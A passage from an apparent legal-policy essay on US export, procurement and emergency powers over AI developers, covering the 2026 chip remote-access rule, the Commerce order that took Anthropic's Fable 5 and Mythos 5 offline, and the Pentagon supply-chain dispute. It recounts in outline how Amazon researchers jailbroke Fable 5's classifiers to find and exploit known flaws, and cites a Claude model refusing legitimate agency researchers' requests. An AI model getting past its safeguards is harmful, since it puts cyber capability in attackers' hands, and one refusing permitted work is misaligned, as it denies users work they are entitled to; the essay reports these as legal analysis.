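- A seller is expected to get details of the operator's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
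- An operator that was already providing this much computing must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content to people, provided the exporter reports it.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence for some of these arrangements, specifically those in which a listed-country company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS's claims about past arrangements matter to companies that believed they were acting legally, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as "contestable".

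Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 800 to a Chinese company. Those 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the new rule applies, although the customer uses only 40 per cent of the centre. If a centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to the same customer, the rented chips total only 9.5 million TPP. But the customer uses 60 per cent of the centre, so BIS would say the older rule applies.

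A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. The Commerce secretary can add countries to this list. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier files monthly reports.

### Whether the statute allows it

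The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip sends none of these to the customer. BIS argues that switching a chip to a forbidden use is itself a transfer within the country, and that it may control what happens to chips after export. That reading is plausible for a seller who ships new chips knowing who will rent them, but harder to apply to a foreign operator that merely accepts a new customer.

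The government's own record weakens its position. BIS had earlier advised that computing services were not subject to its rules, and WilmerHale notes that the agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over access through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. An agency may support a bill only to remove doubt about a power it already has, but a judge could take BIS's support as evidence that it lacks the power.

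The rule may still last for years without a court deciding whether it is lawful. Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency decisions, so an operator would have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait to be penalised and raise the objection as a defence. Few companies that depend on Nvidia chips would want to risk that. Congress could also settle the question by passing the bill.

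BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Ten months earlier, BIS had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China by replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences with case-by-case review, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). CNN reports that the government has since approved several Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 and takes a quarter of the revenue.

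### Whose power the chip rule limits

The government justifies the rule by citing foreign threats. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the global military balance. An American developer could also use a private capability for some of these, but the rule doesn't limit how much computing power such a developer may gather.

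If Ben's employer, a frontier developer headquartered in California, puts 100,000 chips in Malaysia for its own use, it needs no licence under the new five-country provision as long as its supplier files the monthly reports. It does need a licence to rent 800 H100s in the same building to a Chinese company, because the remote-access provision has no exception for American operators. National Law Review points out that this provision doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

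The rule may therefore concentrate AI capability among American developers by making computing scarcer for their Chinese rivals. Davidson and his co-authors thought rival groups with equal access to advanced AI might keep each other in check, and the rule reduces the number of possible rivals. But the main beneficiaries of equal access might include the Chinese state, which nobody in China can easily restrain. Someone could reasonably support the rule on security grounds and still want a separate limit on what American developers do with their lead.

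### What still reaches a company that moves

Leaving a country doesn't remove every law that applied there. Some rules follow a product, a chip or a person.

| What the rule follows | Example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The market | The EU AI Act applies to a company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. | Models that nobody offers or uses there |
| The chip | American export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and still cover them once they are inside a foreign server. | Chips made without that technology |
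| The person | The Economic Espionage Act covers trade secret theft abroad by American citizens and permanent residents, and by anyone who commits part of the crime in the United States. | Countries that won't hand over the suspect |
| The owners | American tax law generally treats a company that moves its parent abroad as still American if its former shareholders own 80 per cent or more of the new parent. | Companies that really change hands |

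Moving abroad can also subject a company to more export restrictions. If Ben's employer moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore, it would lose the exemption for American companies and need a licence for new chips in Malaysia. It could try the Gulf states instead, but BIS requires licences for advanced chips there too. If it took weights or technical data with it, other export rules might apply.

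The EU AI Act has the widest reach because few developers want to give up European customers. It covers foreign companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. A foreign developer of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $33 billion in sales, roughly what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

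The Act is weaker on models that are never sold. Its preamble excludes a model that the developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. Stix and colleagues think that the Act can still be read to cover much internal use. If Ben used the unreleased model to design a medicine for European patients, a regulator could argue that the model was essential to the product. If he used it to trade shares in New York, the Act would probably not apply, whether his company was registered in Delaware, Nevada or Singapore.

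## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline: export control of AI models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer in the world. The department used the same export law as the November 2026 chip rule, which controls computing hardware that has gone abroad. In the June order, it used that law to restrict who could use the models, although customers never received the models themselves.

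### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners that use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that might help a hacker. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected.

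On the evening of 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, called senior officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

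At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic's executives could not safely ignore the letter while disputing it.

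Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Customers lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before going offline for almost three weeks.

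### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes from officials who spoke to reporters and from an X post by David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. Tom's Hardware summarises the post. Anthropic's account comes from unnamed sources and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Question | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
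|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | It got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. | It got Fable 5 to find a few minor software flaws, all already known. Other public models could find them without any bypass. |
| Did Anthropic have a chance to fix it? | Officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. | Officials phoned at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. |
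| Had anyone misused it? | Officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. | The White House never raised this with the company, which bans the use of its products from China. |
| Why Anthropic? | No other model on the market was as capable. Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. | The order was probably a misunderstanding, and the same standard would halt nearly every new frontier model. |

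The suspicion about China is the weakest part of the government's account. It comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor, which could not learn what evidence the government had.

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak has more support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. In the most worrying result, Fable 5 wrote code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and all of them could write the same code. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the tests itself, so neither source is fully independent. But Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the tests, which makes a false claim less likely.

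Even if Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's customers from using that capability, and Amazon had found a gap in them within two days. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The gap Amazon found was small, but it might have been an early sign of a larger one.

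Anthropic answered that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that withdraws one model over a narrow jailbreak would have to withdraw every model. I think the dispute is about how much evidence a regulator needs before acting against a rare but serious danger, and no statute set a standard for that.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government tests. According to DW, when Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

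### The legal steps behind the letter

Lutnick claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs within his department.

These regulations also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Suppose Ana, the engineer from the earlier examples, is a French citizen working in San Francisco on a visa. If her employer showed her the design of a controlled chip, the law would treat the design as having gone to France. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

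BIS normally changes its regulations by publishing a rule. When it wants to act faster, it can send an "is informed" letter, a private letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying particular Chinese chip companies, often before it published a wider rule. It had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

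Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. He had relied on two provisions, and neither fits the order well.

- **15 C.F.R. 744.22** lets BIS require a licence for exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied to citizens of every foreign country, whether or not they had anything to do with an army. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.
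- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This is closer to what officials were worried about, but Congress meant it for technologies that the government had first identified in a process that includes other agencies and public notice.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through that process. They also asked whether other developers' models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

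### Weights, outputs and access

A licence requirement for exports only matters if something is exported, and it isn't obvious that anything is when a person in Canada types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Lawyers have looked separately at the model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights are the cleanest fit for export law, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

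Some outputs might count as exports too. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 told someone abroad how to build such a tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported technology. This theory avoids the question of whether anything reached the user, who plainly has the answer. The difficulty is that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any kind of answer or any controlled item that answers would help build.

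The order mostly restricted access to the models, which is the hardest restriction for the government to justify. In 2016 BIS explained that a person who could access technology but hasn't done so has not received it, because nothing has been revealed to them. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees only answers, not the weights or source code, so according to the Harvard essay it is a considerable stretch to call this access a release. If it isn't a release, the Commerce Department had no power to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

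The department's best reply would be that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models, so access can transfer at least part of a capability. The essay responds by comparing distillation with BIS's treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. Treating distillation more strictly would be inconsistent.

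Rozenshtein is often cited on the government's side because he called its legal authority plausible. He wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public, and his view of access is close to the Harvard essay's. He notes that the House would hardly have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if export law already covered remote access. But he sees one way the government could justify a total ban. If Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, the government might argue that it had to block all foreign use to prevent the dangerous exports. The legality of the order would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed.

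Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software, 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which is plausible for software that has spread widely, according to the Harvard essay. The exception creates a dilemma for the government, because if using Fable 5 transfers its technology, Anthropic had already transferred that technology to the public before the letter arrived, and if using it transfers nothing, there was no export to license. The government could respond that Fable 5 was never freely available, since Anthropic's terms restrict what customers do with the model and exclude China. The exception would be little help for Mythos 5, which only selected partners had.

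It isn't clear that another statute would have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law that authorizes them exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers may count as such materials.

I think the order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but probably not as applied to customers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. No judge has ruled on the order.

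### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion, an American company whose software helps lawyers draft and manage cases, had been building Fable 5 into its product. Its developers in Canada lost access along with everyone else.

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also cited the protection for informational materials. Like anyone challenging the chip rule, Legion would probably have had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

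The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. Judges sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too short-lived to litigate in time, but someone has to keep the case going, and Legion already had what it wanted. Anthropic also had reason to negotiate, because it needed the department's goodwill for its next model as well as this one.

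The Commerce Department can therefore use the same legal theory again. Courts are unlikely to rule on many orders of this kind, since a company whose main product is offline will usually settle first.

### The rule on weights that never took effect

Before June 2026 the government had tried to control models by regulation. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created the first export control on model weights. That control would have applied worldwide to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California's SB 53 uses.

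Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it through the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay gives May 2025, the date of the announcement. But when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control on weights that his department had promised not to enforce. That control would not have served his purpose anyway, because it covered copies of the weights, and Anthropic's customers had none.

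Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule deleted the entry for model weights from the control list. The written rules on models are therefore looser than they were in June, though the government has shown that it will act against a particular model. If Ana copied her employer's weights and sent them to a friend in France today, she would risk prosecution for trade secret theft, but no entry on the list specifically requires a licence for the weights. Older rules on embargoed countries and military users could still apply. BIS could also require a licence by letter, but only if it learned of her plan before she sent the weights.

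BIS sends these letters privately, so nobody outside the government can be sure how many AI developers have received one. The public learned about Anthropic's within hours because Axios reported it and Anthropic announced it.

### GPT-5.6 and the next model

Within two weeks the government had limited another developer's model without sending a letter. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

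OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. It began a limited preview on 26 June and told the government who was taking part. According to Fortune, OpenAI presented this as voluntary cooperation, in contrast with Anthropic's situation. An executive order President Trump had signed in early June also described its system as voluntary. It let developers give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

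The request is hard to call purely voluntary, because the government had just shut down a competitor's best product. After the Anthropic order, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the events called this "a de-facto licensing regime". CNA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

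OpenAI's delay amounted in practice to advance approval, though no statute required it. This arrangement is quicker to set up and easier to adjust than a licensing law. But a developer that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge in court, and the public has no published standard for judging whether the government treats rival developers alike.

### What the order could and couldn't restrain

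The order took effect far faster than most legal constraints on developers do. Officials heard from Amazon on a Thursday evening, and the models were offline by Friday night. The officials did not have to prove that anyone had suffered harm, hold a hearing or publish their reasons. By comparison, xAI ran its turbines in Mississippi for more than a year without an air permit while the NAACP looked for a way to stop it.

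Acting quickly is valuable when the danger is a cyberattack, because officials can't undo one. Publishing the evidence might also teach others the jailbreak. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have had no option except one-off private orders.

The same features make the power easy to abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that the government gave no warning, published no rule that Anthropic could have followed, and restricted one company while others sold models with advanced cyber abilities. An official could use such an order to punish a company that had quarrelled with the administration, and some observers suspected that happened here because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence is inconclusive. The administration lifted the order quickly once Anthropic changed its safeguards, which suggests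 that it cared about the jailbreak, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a transparent process set out in a statute. Days before the letter, Amodei had proposed such a power, with protections against political favouritism.

As a check on an insider, the order had a more basic problem, because it restricted people by nationality.

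| Who | Under the order of 12 June | After the changes of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's American staff | Needed no licence for either model | No change |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Needed a licence for both | Could use Mythos 5 |
| American customers | Needed no licence, but lost both models because Anthropic couldn't check nationality | Listed organisations regained Mythos 5, including for their foreign employees |
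| Foreign customers | Needed a licence for both | No change |

Suppose Ben, the executive who runs an unreleased model for his private business, is an American citizen and his employer receives the same letter. He can keep using the model, but if two of his five colleagues on the project are foreign, they have to stop, which leaves fewer people who might report him.

An order like this can create a private capability. Before 12 June, anyone outside the banned countries could buy Fable 5. For almost three weeks afterwards, no customer could, but the order didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using it. Then Lutnick chose which organisations would get Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Davidson and his co-authors worry about a few people having exclusive access to advanced AI, and here a single official could decide who those people were.

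The order also depended on the model being on sale. Amazon could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, and Amazon's report prompted the government to act. Outsiders cannot jailbreak a model that only a company's executives use. In principle a letter could cover an unreleased model, and the deemed-export rule would apply most clearly to foreign staff who handle its weights. But officials would first have to know that the model existed.

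Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government, according to Nolan. Anthropic had told the government about its launch in advance and still lost its best product three days later. A developer could avoid the same outcome by keeping its strongest model in-house and using it to run its own businesses. It would give up the revenue from selling access, but that loss matters less as the model becomes more valuable to the company that holds it.

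After the order cut off hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain that had been using Fable 5, politicians in Britain and France called for AI that Washington couldn't switch off. If they succeed, more countries will have advanced models and any single developer's lead will matter less. But a government that builds its own model can also keep that capability to itself.

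## Emergency and procurement powers: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, four months before the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. If it refused, he would either exclude the company from defence work as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since he was calling Claude a security risk while claiming the military needed it. Hegseth carried out the first threat. The lawsuits that followed show how quickly the government can act against a developer and how much of that action judges will undo.

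### Two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built them a special version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

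In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause letting it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

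The Pentagon answered that the military, not a company, should decide how it fights. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But officials also had a practical worry, because a commander who relies on a model has to know beforehand that it will work. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, although Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier of critical systems creates such uncertainty whenever it keeps control over lawful military uses.

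Hegseth set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. Anthropic publicly refused the day before. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced in a post that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the ban, if applied literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the computers that run its models.

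### Two designations and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", relying on two statutes. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

One statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into military networks through malware on a USB drive, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Another, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

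Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures challenged in the San Francisco case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

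On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Agencies were also still discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

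Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary planning sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

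On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The statute did not require a bad motive, and he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The Pentagon had skipped the notice that FASCSA normally requires, but the majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

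Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. As part of its evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be an incident Lin had also examined, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. It is weak evidence about a version built for the military, which the Pentagon tests before use. The majority had a stronger argument that training can produce refusals that nobody discovers until an operation is under way.

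Katsas's reading is too broad because it would let the Pentagon designate any frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, described the choice this leaves a contractor: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

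The courts disagreed about whether the government was retaliating, but their rulings don't formally conflict because they interpret different statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the FASCSA designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work.

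On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by late that month. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

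### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. He never did, so no judge has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Three of its powers matter most to an AI developer.

- **Priority orders** (section 101) make a company fill a defence order before its other work. In March 2020 Trump invoked this power to have General Motors make ventilators.
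- **Allocation** (also section 101) lets the government decide who gets materials, services and facilities. Officials used it in April 2020 to keep medical masks in the country. They could try to use it to direct chips or cloud computing towards one developer and away from another.
- **Compelled information** (section 705) lets the government demand records, reports and testimony, either to administer the Act or to study the country's industrial capacity.

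Rozenshtein concludes that the legality of using the Act against Anthropic depends on what exactly the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. The demands below run roughly from easiest to hardest to justify.

| Demand | Power | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell officials what an unreleased model can do | Compelled information | The request must serve the Act's purposes. |
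| Supply a model already on sale, on its usual terms | Priority order | Few |
| Supply the same model without limits on its use | Priority order | A supplier may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It is unclear whether limits on use are such terms. |
| Supply a model the company has only used itself | Priority order | The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any for two years. |
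| Hand over the weights for good | Priority order or allocation | The Act once let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. |
| Retrain a model to remove its refusals | Priority order | A supplier may refuse to provide something it doesn't supply. The developer could also argue that the government was compelling it to speak. |

The exceptions for items and terms of sale protect a developer only by default, because the Commerce Department can override them. A developer that already delivers its weights to some customers would also find it harder to object to delivering them to the government.

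Suppose officials suspect that Ben, the executive who runs an unreleased model for his private business, is gathering dangerous power. Section 705 is probably their best tool under the Act. Unlike the controls on exports and mergers, it does not require a sale, a deal or a foreign customer. It also works if Ben controls the board, since it doesn't require the company's consent. But unless every developer has to report regularly, officials can only ask about a model if they have some reason to suspect it exists.

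President Biden tried to create such a duty in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports had to cover the training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for emergencies and military supply, not for general regulation of an industry. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reports.

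Most of the Act's powers also have an expiry date. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, and the extension in force when Hegseth made his threat appears to have run to 30 September 2026. Using those powers after that date would require another renewal. A president would still have other options if they lapsed. When the Act expired in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on older procurement statutes.

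Wilfully disobeying a priority order under the Act carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, compared with up to 20 years in prison under export law. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, so a developer that refuses can get a hearing before it hands anything over, although its executives would face personal risk.

### Seizure, secrecy and emergency powers

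Presidents have sometimes claimed the power to take over private companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had no authority to do so. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of seizure in labour disputes. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. An order seizing an AI developer without a statute behind it would probably fail for the same reason.

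An old statute still in force, 50 U.S.C. 3816, gives the president a limited power of seizure. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces, and can take possession of a company's plant if it refuses to deliver them. The government might argue that model weights are articles, but a judge might conclude that Congress had factories in mind and that a general-purpose model is not for the exclusive use of the armed forces.

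If the government had lawful authority to take a model, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require it to pay just compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this protection can cover trade secrets. But the owner's remedy is usually money, so the clause would make a seizure expensive but usually wouldn't prevent it. It would be very hard to estimate a fair price for a capability nobody else has, and the lawsuit over the price might last for years while the government used the model.

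The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main sanctions statute, lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and the property involves a foreign interest. A determined administration might claim such an interest because some developers have foreign investors, but Ben's private use of an American company's model would still not be a foreign threat. Judges do enforce limits on the Act, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs.

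Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Several thousand of these orders are in force, and inventors subject to them can claim compensation. The Act would rarely apply to an unreleased model, because developers usually protect weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. If it did apply, an order would keep the capability private by forbidding its owner to publish it.

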